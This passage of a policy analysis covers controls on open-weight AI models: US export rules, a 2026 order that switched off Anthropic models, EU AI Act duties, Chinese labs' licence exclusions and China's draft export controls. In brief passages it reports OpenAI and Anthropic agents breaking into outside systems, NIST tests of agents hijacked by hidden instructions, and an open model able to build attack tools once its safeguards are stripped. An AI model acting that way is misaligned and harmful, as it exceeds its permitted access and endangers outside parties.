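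The United States has come close to controlling weights once. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not cover published weights, because the Commerce Department judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule, and the department deleted the control on weights in November 2026. Neither administration has tried to require a licence to publish weights.

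The government would need another law to stop Americans from downloading foreign weights. The president imposes most sanctions under a 1977 emergency powers act, but Congress has amended it to protect the import of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on that amendment in 2020 to block the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. No court has decided whether model weights are informational material. The Commerce Department's supply-chain authority is a more promising basis for a ban, though it is better suited to restricting companies that sell or host a model than students who download one.

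Congress could pass a ban, as it did with TikTok, but the ban would face a free-speech challenge. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. A graduate student who wants to study Kimi K3's weights could rely on both decisions. The government would answer that weights are trillions of numbers that nobody reads and work more like a machine than a text.

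The Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding the TikTok law would give the government only limited help in defending a wider ban on Chinese models. The justices relied mainly on the app's collection of Americans' data, and a model run on someone's own computer sends no data to its developer. The government could more easily defend a rule against hosting Chinese models for paying customers, because that rule would regulate a business and leave private study alone.

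A legal ban would also be hard to enforce, because thousands of people already have the current models and can copy them to one another. It would stop companies with legal departments but have little effect on anyone else.

### The order that switched off Anthropic's models

The government can control a model much more easily when the developer keeps the weights. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

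Companies can usually split a hosted service by region, as Apple did with its app stores. This order instead divided users by whether they were foreign persons, a category that includes a German engineer in Seattle on a work visa but not an American in Berlin. An internet address can reveal where a user is but not whether she is a foreign person, so Anthropic had to treat everyone alike. The theory of the Brussels effect predicts one compliant version for the whole world in such a case, but Anthropic had no compliant version, so for a time nobody had access to the models.

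About two weeks later, Anthropic got permission to release Mythos 5 to certain federal agencies and companies, according to TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026), which cites CNBC. Fable 5 was still unavailable on 1 July. OpenAI also scaled back the launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. Anthropic has since put newer Fable models on public sale.

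The order reached every user because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. If the department sent Moonshot a similar letter about Kimi K3, Moonshot could at most close its own service, and every downloaded copy and every other host would keep working. The order was also legally ambitious because it treated the use of a hosted model as an export, although customers received only the model's answers. The department had long held that renting out computing power over a network was not an export.

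The shutdown also gave customers a reason to want open weights. A European bank that had built its systems on Fable 5 lost them because of a letter to a company in San Francisco. If it had been running GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model then current, on its own machines, it would have been unaffected. CNBC's sources argued that restrictions on American labs help Chinese ones, and named Coinbase and Shopify among the companies adopting Chinese models. But those companies were trying to cut costs, and Lindy, a start-up that moved all its traffic to DeepSeek, gave the same reason. There is little sign yet that the shutdown moved customers. If the government orders another, customers could start paying for Chinese open models because they are more reliable, and labs abroad would gain more from publishing weights.

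### The arguments over a wider ban

The fullest case for wider restriction is a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China released on 20 November 2026. The committees spent seven months examining how American companies use Chinese models, using documents from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. They compare these models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment was a threat, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

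The committees think models will be harder to remove than telecom equipment, because copies are far harder to trace and can take months to replace. An inspector can find a radio on a tower, but a company can download a model once, retrain it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The difficulty of tracing copies is a good argument for keeping records of which models are in use, and one chapter of the committees' recommendations is called "Know What Is Running".

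It is a weaker argument for a ban because a model differs from a phone network. Network equipment usually depends on the manufacturer for updates and repairs, which can give the manufacturer access to the network. A model on an American host's servers runs without the lab's involvement and sends it no data. Many customers can also replace a model cheaply, as Lindy did when it moved all its traffic. Only companies that have trained a model heavily on their own data are in the position of the rural phone companies.

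Behaviour built into the weights is harder to rule out. *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (TechRepublic, 2026) summarises some of the evidence, from tests by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST tested how easily hidden malicious instructions could hijack a model working as an agent. The most secure DeepSeek model it tested was 12 times more likely to follow them than American reference models. In another test, a DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. These results apply only to the versions NIST tested. They show weak safeguards, which is a reason for a company to test a model before using it, but they are not evidence of deliberate sabotage, which ordinary testing might miss.

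The committees also worry about hackers. In September, an American lab reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The committees say Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Z.ai model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In South Korea, an attacker who broke into several banks reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

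This is a serious reason to want labs to publish less, but it does little to justify a ban on American buyers. Criminals would ignore the ban, so if American companies had to stop using Z.ai's model, defenders would lose it while attackers kept it. Restricting buyers or hosts would help against hackers only if it persuaded foreign labs to stop publishing.

The committees also worry that companies will come to depend on models that are cheap now and expensive later. They point to the new licences that require large commercial users to negotiate. Open weights limit this danger, because a company that dislikes next year's terms can keep using this year's model, though it would still fall behind if its rivals paid for the new one.

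On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir and other organisations published a letter asking policymakers to preserve access to downloadable models, which they said support research and competition and give companies control over their own data. Several signatories have an obvious interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft hosts open models, and Meta publishes its own. But nearly 200 American start-ups, most of which presumably sell neither chips nor cloud services, have made a similar case, saying that losing cheap models would raise their costs and strengthen the large closed labs.

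Anthropic, which would gain customers from a ban, did not sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company opposed a blanket ban. He wants lower-risk open models to remain available, stricter evaluation of any system capable of serious harm, tighter chip controls, and action against large-scale distillation.

How much a ban would hurt American users depends on how many of them rely on Chinese models, and the evidence is mixed. The three most popular models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese, but OpenRouter attracts developers who choose models by price. Among businesses in Ramp's data that buy AI, few pay a platform that serves open models. A ban would therefore badly hurt a fairly small group and leave most companies unaffected, at least for now.

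Some of the demand would also move abroad. A German or Indian competitor could keep using Kimi K3 while an American start-up paid more for a closed model. The start-up could instead send its requests to a host in Singapore or open an office there, and American hosts would lose the business. Officials would then know less about which models were in use, since they can ask Amazon which models it runs but have little power over a foreign host. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times said a ban would be unenforceable. They are hardly neutral, but the difficulty of barring downloads supports their claim.

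A good American open model would weaken the arguments both for and against a ban, because a ban would do less harm and companies would have less reason to use Chinese models even if they were allowed to. According to the House Select Committee on China's announcement of the findings, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. They concluded that the United States has no open model that competes at the price and performance customers want, and their first set of recommendations is about building one.

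### What each kind of ban would take from a lab

The table shows how each of four kinds of American ban would change what a lab gains from publishing its weights, if the government adopted only that one.

| Gain from publishing | Purchasing ban | Host liability | Entity Listing | Download ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from American hosts | Falls with the number of buyers covered | Mostly lost | Legally allowed | Lost |
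| American customers for the lab's own service | Lost among buyers covered | Kept | Kept if the lab has the chips to serve them | Fewer, since Americans cannot try the weights |
| Income from other countries | Kept | Kept, except through American hosts | Kept if the lab has the chips to serve them | Kept |
| Reputation among researchers | Kept | Mostly kept | Kept | Weaker in the United States |

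A ban on government purchases alone takes away very little of any of these gains. A ban covering all American companies would remove most of the income, but it would do the same to closed Chinese models, so it would make the American market less valuable without giving a lab much reason to keep its weights private. It could even encourage publication if its definition of derivative models were loose, because companies might still be allowed to use a retrained copy of a model but not the lab's own service.

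Host liability is the most direct penalty on publishing, since it would not affect a lab that sells only from its own servers. In the earlier invented example, a ban on local hosts made the lab keep its weights private. Host liability could also harm the Americans it is meant to protect. Airbnb now runs Qwen through American hosts, which keeps its customers' data away from Alibaba. Without those hosts, a company that wanted a Chinese model and could not run one itself would have to send its data to the lab or to a host in another country. Fees from foreign hosts would also offset some of the lab's losses. In the example, publishing would pay again if those fees replaced more than half of the lost hosting income.

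Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but it has published several models since, and Amazon hosts its GLM-5.3. Listing restricts what American companies may send to a lab, but not what they may download from it or pay it. The restrictions make the lab's next model harder to train, and a lab short of chips has more reason to want fees from other companies that host its models. Nervous American companies might still avoid hosting a listed lab's models, even though the law allows it.

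Treasury sanctions, which Bessent mentioned, would be much harsher than an Entity Listing, though officials and journalists sometimes call both "blacklisting". Americans generally may not pay a company under full sanctions, so the lab's fees from Amazon and Microsoft would stop. Banks in other countries often refuse such customers too, to protect their own access to dollars. A sanctioned lab could still publish its weights, but it would struggle to collect money for them almost anywhere outside China.

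A download ban would cut off more American users than any other restriction, but it is also the least likely to survive in court. A lab would still have its users in Asia, Europe, Africa and Latin America, and the effect on them would depend on how Congress wrote the ban. They would notice no change if Hugging Face had to block only American visitors. If it had to delete the files, they would need another source, and for the largest models most of them would also need a host outside the United States.

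## Why do some labs publish weights but exclude certain countries?

Unlike a government ban, a licence exclusion is a lab's own decision to stay out of a market, and the lab still posts the weights where anyone can download them. Meta, Tencent and MiniMax have all excluded the European Union this way. The EU's AI Act doesn't seem to fully explain these exclusions, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai face the same Act and have published leading models under licences that exclude nobody.

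### What the AI Act asks of a lab that publishes weights

The Act's duties apply to a model's provider, the organisation that develops a general-purpose model and first supplies it on the EU market in the course of business, even free of charge. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, treats uploading a model to a public hub for download in the EU as supplying it. So a lab in Shanghai that posts weights on Hugging Face is normally a provider.

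A provider has to:

- document the model, its training and its test results, and show regulators the documents on request
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets owners refuse to have their works used for training
- publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

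Labs that release models under free and open-source licences do not have to prepare documentation, give information to other companies or appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of what they trained on, because published weights reveal little about the training data.

To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and pass on the model without paying. Licences that allow only research use, or that require companies above a certain size to get separate permission, do not qualify. Many of the newest Chinese licences therefore fail, including those for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K3 (which charges hosts fees) and MiniMax's language model M3. A licence that excludes a whole country would also fail, because the Commission rejects even identity checks that unfairly discriminate by country of origin.

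The exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models. Their providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 training operations. They must also assess and reduce the model's risks for as long as it is available, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. A provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it can't base that argument on its safeguards.

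An August 2026 commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu equated the threshold with about 70 billion parameters, which would catch most Chinese flagships. But the Act counts computation, and a common rule of thumb puts that at six times the number of parameters used per token (a word or piece of a word) times the number of tokens in the training data. Tencent's latest flagship, Hy4, has 770 billion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token:

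> 10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 34 trillion tokens

Tencent would have needed about 34 trillion tokens of training text to cross the threshold, or somewhat less if it then did a lot of further training. A large lab could train on that much text, but it could also publish a very large model without crossing the threshold.

The EU AI Act exempts labs from some paperwork when they publish a model's weights, but only if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold. Above the threshold, a lab that sells its model in Europe only through its own API has to do the same paperwork as one that publishes the weights. Losing the exemption is therefore a weaker reason to keep weights private than it first appears.

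### Enforcement and the two codes

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

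The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than thirty providers. TIC en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two lines of inquiry. The first concerned the safety of the most advanced models, after OpenAI and Anthropic agents had broken into outside systems that summer. The second concerned copyright and transparency, and focused on providers that had not joined voluntary talks or had not published a training-data summary. The second matters more to open-weight labs, because even labs exempt from some other duties must publish the summary.

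In September, asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) again described the Commission questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. The most visible enforcement has therefore concerned American companies that keep their best weights private and can withdraw a model by switching it off. A recall order against an open-weight lab could at most remove the files from Hugging Face.

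Companies can also sign voluntary codes that show how to comply. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories, plus xAI for the safety chapter only. The list included Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta or any Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign have to explain to the AI Office how they will comply instead.

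A second code covers the marking of AI-generated content, which the Act has required since 2 August 2026. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. They include Meta this time, and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, but none of the large Chinese model developers (European Commission, 2026). Huxiu's commentary suggested that signing and then promoting open weights in Europe might prompt Beijing to restrict their export. A simpler explanation for the Chinese developers' absence is that the marking duty falls on whoever offers a chatbot or image generator to the public, so a lab that only publishes weights has little to gain from signing. The commentary also took the Commission to be treating non-signatories as high-risk, but the Commission has promised only that signatories will have less paperwork and more certainty.

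MiniMax, a Chinese lab, is on neither list but still does a good part of what the Act requires. Its *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) follows the Commission's template and names an EU representative, Prighter, the firm that Mätzler founded. It reports training data of more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video. MiniMax says M3 reached the EU market on 1 June 2026 and dates the summary 22 July. Providers are supposed to finish the summary before the release, so MiniMax was apparently seven weeks late, though the summary was done eleven days before the start of fines.

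Two of MiniMax's answers on the form may be inaccurate. MiniMax ticked the box for having signed the general-purpose code, but the Commission's list omits it. The Commission warns that new signatures can take time to appear, so this may be a delay or a mistake. MiniMax also listed only its own models as sources of AI-generated training data, although Anthropic had accused it in February of distilling Claude. Any lab that has distilled a rival's model must either admit this publicly on the form or give a false answer to a regulator that can fine it.

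The summary is public on MiniMax's website, and the company's *Terms & Policy* page presents it as help for customers who want to use M3 in the EU. This is a small Brussels effect of the kind Siegmann and Anderljung expected, in which one set of documents serves the whole world.

### Can a lab pass its duties to someone else?

The Commission's guidelines let a lab avoid the provider's duties by excluding the EU. Suppose a lab supplies a model to a company in Singapore, which builds it into a product it sells in Germany. The lab would normally be the model's provider and owe the duties. But if the lab has ruled out distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the Singaporean company becomes the provider. The law firm Freshfields reads the passage the same way.

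That reading has limits, because the guidelines don't bind the courts and the passage concerns a model that the lab first supplied outside the EU. It doesn't settle the case of a lab that posts weights on a website open to Europeans and relies on the licence to exclude them. The lab could argue that it isn't supplying a market where it forbids all use. A regulator could answer that the lab knows Europeans are downloading the files.

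The company that inherits the duties can hardly perform them, since it would have to summarise training data it has never seen. By contrast, a European company that retrains an ordinary open model becomes a provider only if its own training uses more than about a third of the computation that went into the original, and even then it has to document only what it changed. Excluding the EU therefore leaves almost no lawful way to build a European product on the model, rather than just shifting the duties to another company.

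| How the lab releases the model | EU duties it keeps |
|---|---|
| Apache or MIT licence, below the systemic-risk threshold | Copyright policy and training-data summary |
| Licence that makes large companies seek permission, below the threshold | All the ordinary duties |
| Any licence that allows EU use, above the threshold | All the ordinary duties and the systemic-risk ones |
| Licence that clearly excludes the EU, and no service sold there | Probably none |
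| Licence that clearly excludes the EU, but an API sold there | The same as if the weights were private |

MiniMax's video model H3 belongs in the last row. Its licence excludes the EU, but MiniMax sells access to H3 worldwide through an API, which the Commission counts as a way of putting a model on the market. Video generators can be general-purpose models under the Act. If H3 is one, the Act requires MiniMax to have a copyright policy and a training-data summary for it despite the exclusion. The exclusion would then save very little paperwork, so MiniMax must have chosen it mostly for other reasons.

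### South Korea's law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and also applies to foreign companies whose AI affects people in the country. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that they are using it and must label its output, with a clear notice on realistic fakes. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, must also manage the models' risks. Foreign companies above a certain size, such as those with a million daily users in the country, must appoint a representative there. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

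These duties mostly apply to whoever runs a service. If a company in Seoul builds a chatbot on downloaded weights, it must inform users and label the output. A foreign lab with no Korean service has little to comply with, and the fine would be trivial for a company of Tencent's size. The Act alone is therefore a poor explanation for excluding Koreans from a licence.

### MiniMax and the Hollywood studios

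MiniMax released H3's weights on 3 August 2026, the day after the EU's marking rules and enforcement powers took effect. Its licence, as quoted by Shinku in the Hugging Face discussion *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, defines the EU, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States as "Excluded Territories". EconoTimes reported in *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026) that MiniMax released an image model, H3-Image, on 10 November under a licence that excludes the same four markets.

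MiniMax's *Q&A About License* attributes the exclusions to changing AI rules in all four markets, especially those on people's likenesses, copyright and harmful content in generated video. MiniMax says the American exclusion also "stems from our ongoing generative video copyright litigation with major Hollywood studios".

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a federal court in California in September 2025 over its video service, Hailuo. They accused it of training on their films without permission and of letting users generate Marvel and Star Wars characters. In May 2026 the judge refused MiniMax's request to dismiss the case, which is now in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. The United States, the largest market on the list, is therefore there mainly because of a private lawsuit. MiniMax also describes American AI regulation as changing rapidly, but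 names no particular rule. The Chinese trade press article *由于版权问题，MiniMax H3被迫取消欧美地区开源* (CBINEWS, 2026) likewise called the exclusion a legal defence and rejected the idea of a political motive.

MiniMax still sells H3 through its API in the United States, where it is being sued. On its own servers, MiniMax can filter requests for characters such as Darth Vader and can end the service if the court orders it to. It could do neither for weights that people in the United States run on their own computers. Any film character they generated would give the studios new evidence, and MiniMax would have supplied the model while already defending the case.

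The contrast with M3 suggests that the type of model affected the decision. Within about two months, the same company put a language model on the EU market, with a representative and the required summary, and kept the weights of a video model out. A video generator is a greater legal risk because anyone can recognise a copied character or a real person's face in its output. The company may well have considered the EU, Britain and South Korea too uncertain for releasing a video model, but evidently not for releasing a language model.

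The exclusions also make commercial sense, so it is hard to isolate the legal motives. Nobody may host H3 in the four excluded markets without MiniMax's permission, so rival hosts can't undercut its API there as they undercut Z.ai's. But if MiniMax had mainly wanted to protect revenue from rich customers, it would probably have excluded Japan too. Japan is wealthy, but its copyright law is unusually permissive about AI training and its AI law carries no penalties, so leaving it off the list is consistent with a decision based mainly on legal risk.

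### Why Tencent dropped its exclusion

Tencent was excluding countries well before MiniMax. Its licence for Hunyuan-Large, a language model released in November 2024, excluded the EU. A month later, its licence for the video model HunyuanVideo excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea, as did the licences for several later Hunyuan models. When Tencent released HunyuanVideo, South Korea's parliament had not yet passed the AI Basic Act and Britain had no general AI law, so Tencent wasn't avoiding existing duties under an AI law in either country. It may have been anticipating new laws, or worrying about existing ones on privacy and copyright.

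Tencent released Hy3 in July 2026, reportedly under a licence that excludes no country. According to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026), it then published the weights of Hy4 on 20 November under Apache 2.0. That licence has no territorial limits, and Tencent can't add any later to the version it has released.

Regulation alone doesn't explain country exclusions. Tencent dropped its exclusions with Hy3, even though Korea's Act had taken effect in January 2026 and the Commission was about to gain the power to fine. By then, the 2025 guidelines had made it clear that a fully open licence removes much of the EU paperwork for models below the threshold, and a licence that excludes countries doesn't qualify. Competition had also grown, and developers in the EU and Korea who couldn't lawfully use Hunyuan could use Qwen, DeepSeek or GLM instead. Competition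 is probably the larger reason for Tencent's change, since Alibaba and DeepSeek were already publishing under unrestricted licences before the guidelines existed.

On 1 December the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported, in *韩国网友不满：中国开源AI大模型不能授权给韩国人用* (2026), that Korean internet users were complaining about open models that Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent had released in November, all of which excluded South Korea. It blamed excessive Korean regulation and said the EU and Britain were excluded too. This can't be true of Tencent's Hy4, but Tencent also publishes image, video and 3D models, and the complaint may concern one of those. If so, Tencent, like MiniMax, now opens its language models to everyone and restricts some models that generate pictures.

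The evidence on Baidu is weaker because it comes from this one article. If the article is right, Baidu has moved in the opposite direction from Tencent, because it published its ERNIE 4.5 language models under Apache 2.0 in mid-2025. Two companies from the same country, facing the same foreign laws, would have changed their licences in opposite ways within about a year and a half. That is hard to explain without looking at the particular models and the legal advice each company received.

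### Meta's European exclusion and its newer models

Meta, an American company, excluded Europeans for yet another reason. Its September 2024 release, Llama 3.2, included models that could read images as well as text. Meta's terms gave people living in the EU, and companies with their main place of business there, no rights to those models. The text-only models remained available to them. All the Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025 could read images, and the same exclusion covered them.

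Meta had blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Its dispute with regulators at the time was mainly about privacy, as they had pressed it to stop training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025, after both releases.

Meta's clause was also narrower than MiniMax's. Europeans could still use a product that an American company had built on Llama 4, but a Berlin start-up could not build the same product. The exclusion therefore hurt European developers more than European consumers.

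On 15 October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model for coding and agents. Three days earlier it had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, whose weights it is withholding. "We will generally not open-source our most powerful models", said its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, citing safety and capabilities. The Dutch company Nebius is one of the hosts offering Muse Spark Open, so Meta does not appear to have repeated the Llama exclusion.

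*Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) argued that the AI Act's exemption is built around this split between open weaker models and closed frontier ones. A month earlier, when Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) had pointed out that the exemption does not cover the strongest models. Meta's split does match the exemption, but this is weak evidence that the Act caused it. Meta would have to give the EU much the same paperwork for Muse Wonder whether its weights were public or private, and Wang's two reasons apply equally in countries with no AI law. Meta also refused to sign the general-purpose code, which suggests it is not eager to please Brussels on this subject.

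### Who obeys an exclusion, and who is liable

People in the excluded countries can generally still get the files. CBINEWS reported in August that some users could no longer download H3 normally, but in November EconoTimes described downloading H3-Image from Hugging Face as one of the ordinary ways to get it. Commenting on MiniMax's explanation of the licence, one user wrote that nothing stops people in the excluded countries from downloading H3 and that "only companies will comply not to risk it".

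A hobbyist in Lyon faces almost no risk but can't easily get permission, because MiniMax's application form asks for a company's full legal name.

For companies, the exclusion works more like a registration requirement. 박 (2026), in *中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한*, reported that MiniMax said it would review an applicant's plans and safeguards before approving use. But when a Hugging Face user asked about the process, a MiniMax representative answered that applicants "will auto get access". If approval is automatic, MiniMax is collecting signed promises of good behavior, which it could later show a court or regulator, without checking anyone's safeguards.

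MiniMax also gets a sales channel through the American software company Comfy, which since September has sold commercial licences for running H3 on a customer's own machines. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026) describes the licences as available globally. Customers can't sell access to the model, so they can't use the licences to compete with MiniMax's API business. An American studio can buy one of these licences, while a Brazilian studio can use the weights free under the ordinary licence if it earns less than $20 million a year from its products.

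The ordinary licence for H3 puts nearly all the legal risk on the user. Atlas Cloud sells hosted access to H3, so it gains if customers fear the licence. Its *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License* quotes the main terms, which make users "entirely responsible" for what they generate and require them to defend and compensate MiniMax if someone sues it over their use. MiniMax's API terms are roughly the reverse. MiniMax promises, with several conditions, to defend API customers against patent and copyright claims, though not trademark ones.

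None of this binds Disney, which never agreed to the licence. A court could treat the American exclusion as a sign that MiniMax tried to avoid further harm. It could also ask why an American company hosted the files, a question Shinku raised on Hugging Face. MiniMax might struggle to enforce the exclusion against someone who ignored it, because it is uncertain whether anyone can own copyright in weights.

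The furthest-reaching clause in H3's licence covers the videos people make with the model. Nobody may use or display "any of their Outputs or results outside the Applicable Territory", meaning in the four excluded markets. Suppose an agency in São Paulo runs H3 on its own computers, as the licence allows, and makes an advertisement for a German client. Showing the advertisement in Berlin would break the licence. The agency would have to use MiniMax's API, buy a separate licence or choose another model. European and American law therefore affects what a Brazilian company can do with H3, but only when it sells to Europe or the United States.

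Excluding some countries may be the reason people in other countries can get the weights at all. MiniMax wrote that it could either wait until the law was clear in every country or publish at once with some countries left out. It described the limit as "not yet" rather than "not ever". MiniMax had reason to present an unpopular decision this way, and it could also have published everywhere, as Tencent did with Hy4. But Hy4 can't generate images of film characters such as Darth Vader, and Tencent, unlike MiniMax, wasn't being sued by three film studios.

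## How do China's own export rules affect what its labs may publish?

Chinese labs can exclude Europe or the United States from a model's licence, as MiniMax did, but they remain subject to Chinese law. For several years the Chinese government encouraged them to publish weights. In October 2026 it proposed export licences for the strongest models, with a much simpler procedure for labs that publish weights than for labs that provide them privately to a foreign customer.

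### Why Beijing has supported open weights

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster warned in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) against taking the speech as approval of every release. The phrase about openness comes from a 2017 government plan that predates today's language models, and Xi said next that AI must stay secure and controllable.

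Part of the attraction is diplomatic. At the same conference, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and promises to help developing countries catch up. Cheung and Wang describe access to models as its main benefit, much as loans are the main benefit of the development bank China set up a decade earlier. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor they cite, expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

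Open weights are also useful within China. Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run them offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut them off. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country but leave its users dependent on one company. Publication helps China's chipmakers too. According to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), DeepSeek got post-training (the stage after the main training run) working for its 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on about 1,000 Huawei Ascend chips, then published low-level software for those chips.

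One possible reason officials did not worry more about weights they could never recall is that few organisations have enough computers to run such large models at a dangerous scale. An engineer at Z.ai made this point to Cheung and Wang, and added that the one country with enough computers, the United States, has stronger models of its own. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents armed with open models, because anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience has to pass identity checks and surveillance. He thinks cyberattacks are a likelier reason for a clampdown. When he wrote in August, American and British government testers had rated the best Chinese models well behind in offensive hacking. Those ratings became less reassuring in September, when Z.ai's newest open model proved able to build complete attack tools.

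### Proposals for tiers

Chinese scholars had been discussing limits on publication for some time. At a May 2026 roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of basic open-source technology would only file a notice. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment before release. Technology central to national security would normally stay closed. Huang Li, another scholar, wanted a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, including any that could help make biological or chemical weapons.

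In July Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

### What the October draft would control

China has kept a catalogue of sensitive technologies since 2001. Companies may not export anything in its "prohibited" part and need a licence to export anything in its "restricted" part. They can export other technology without a licence once they register the contract, according to the Commerce Ministry's 2025 explanation of the catalogue.

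On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export controls, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine (商务部, 2026). The AI exports they would prohibit include models trained on "core data", the most sensitive grade in Chinese data law, and techniques for automatically generating malicious code. Models of any size trained on "important data", the next grade down, would need an export licence.

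Other large models would need one if they meet any of three tests. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang, gives them as:

- at least 10^26 training operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- capability among the world's top ten.

The first number matches South Korea's threshold for extra safety duties and the one in the Biden administration's abandoned control on closed weights. The top-ten test is more unusual. It would keep up with the frontier without the ministry having to revise a number, but it is unclear who would rank the models. A lab also can't be sure of its model's rank before release, because outsiders haven't tested it yet.

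A licence requirement doesn't necessarily stop publication. The ministry's spokesperson explained how the rules would treat different ways of taking a restricted model abroad:

| What the lab does with the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Not an export |
| Puts a light version on users' devices | Not an export |
| Keeps offering weights it has already published | Outside the rules |
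| Publishes weights for the first time | Automatic licence or similar |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar |
| Installs unpublished weights on a foreign customer's machines | Ordinary licence |

With an automatic licence, a lab should be able to apply and release its model almost at once. This is much milder than Chen's proposal, which would have required a security assessment before any frontier release. The simplified procedure presumably doesn't help a lab whose model is prohibited from export, so a model trained on core data would have to stay in China.

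### Which released models cross the line

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion, so both meet the size threshold. DeepSeek's V4-Pro falls below it at 1.6 trillion, but Nanfengchuang counts it among the world's top ten. The new rules would not cover any of the three because their weights are already public. They would cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters and private weights, so Baidu could sell access to it in Malaysia but would need an ordinary licence to install it in a Malaysian bank.

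The computation test would probably cover fewer models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which Luong estimates only just passed the EU's threshold, used about a seventh of the computation needed to reach the Chinese one. Tencent's Hy4 would have needed some 340 trillion tokens of training text to reach the Chinese threshold, ten times as many as it would have needed to reach the EU's.

The Chinese exemption for published models seems to cover more than the EU's. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max fail the EU's open-source test because of their licence conditions, but Nanfengchuang treats both as public, apparently because anyone can download them. It is less clear how the rules would treat a separate paid agreement with a foreign host, such as the one Moonshot wants with large American clouds, because the weights are public but the contract also licenses Chinese technology for use abroad.

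### Registration before the rules are final

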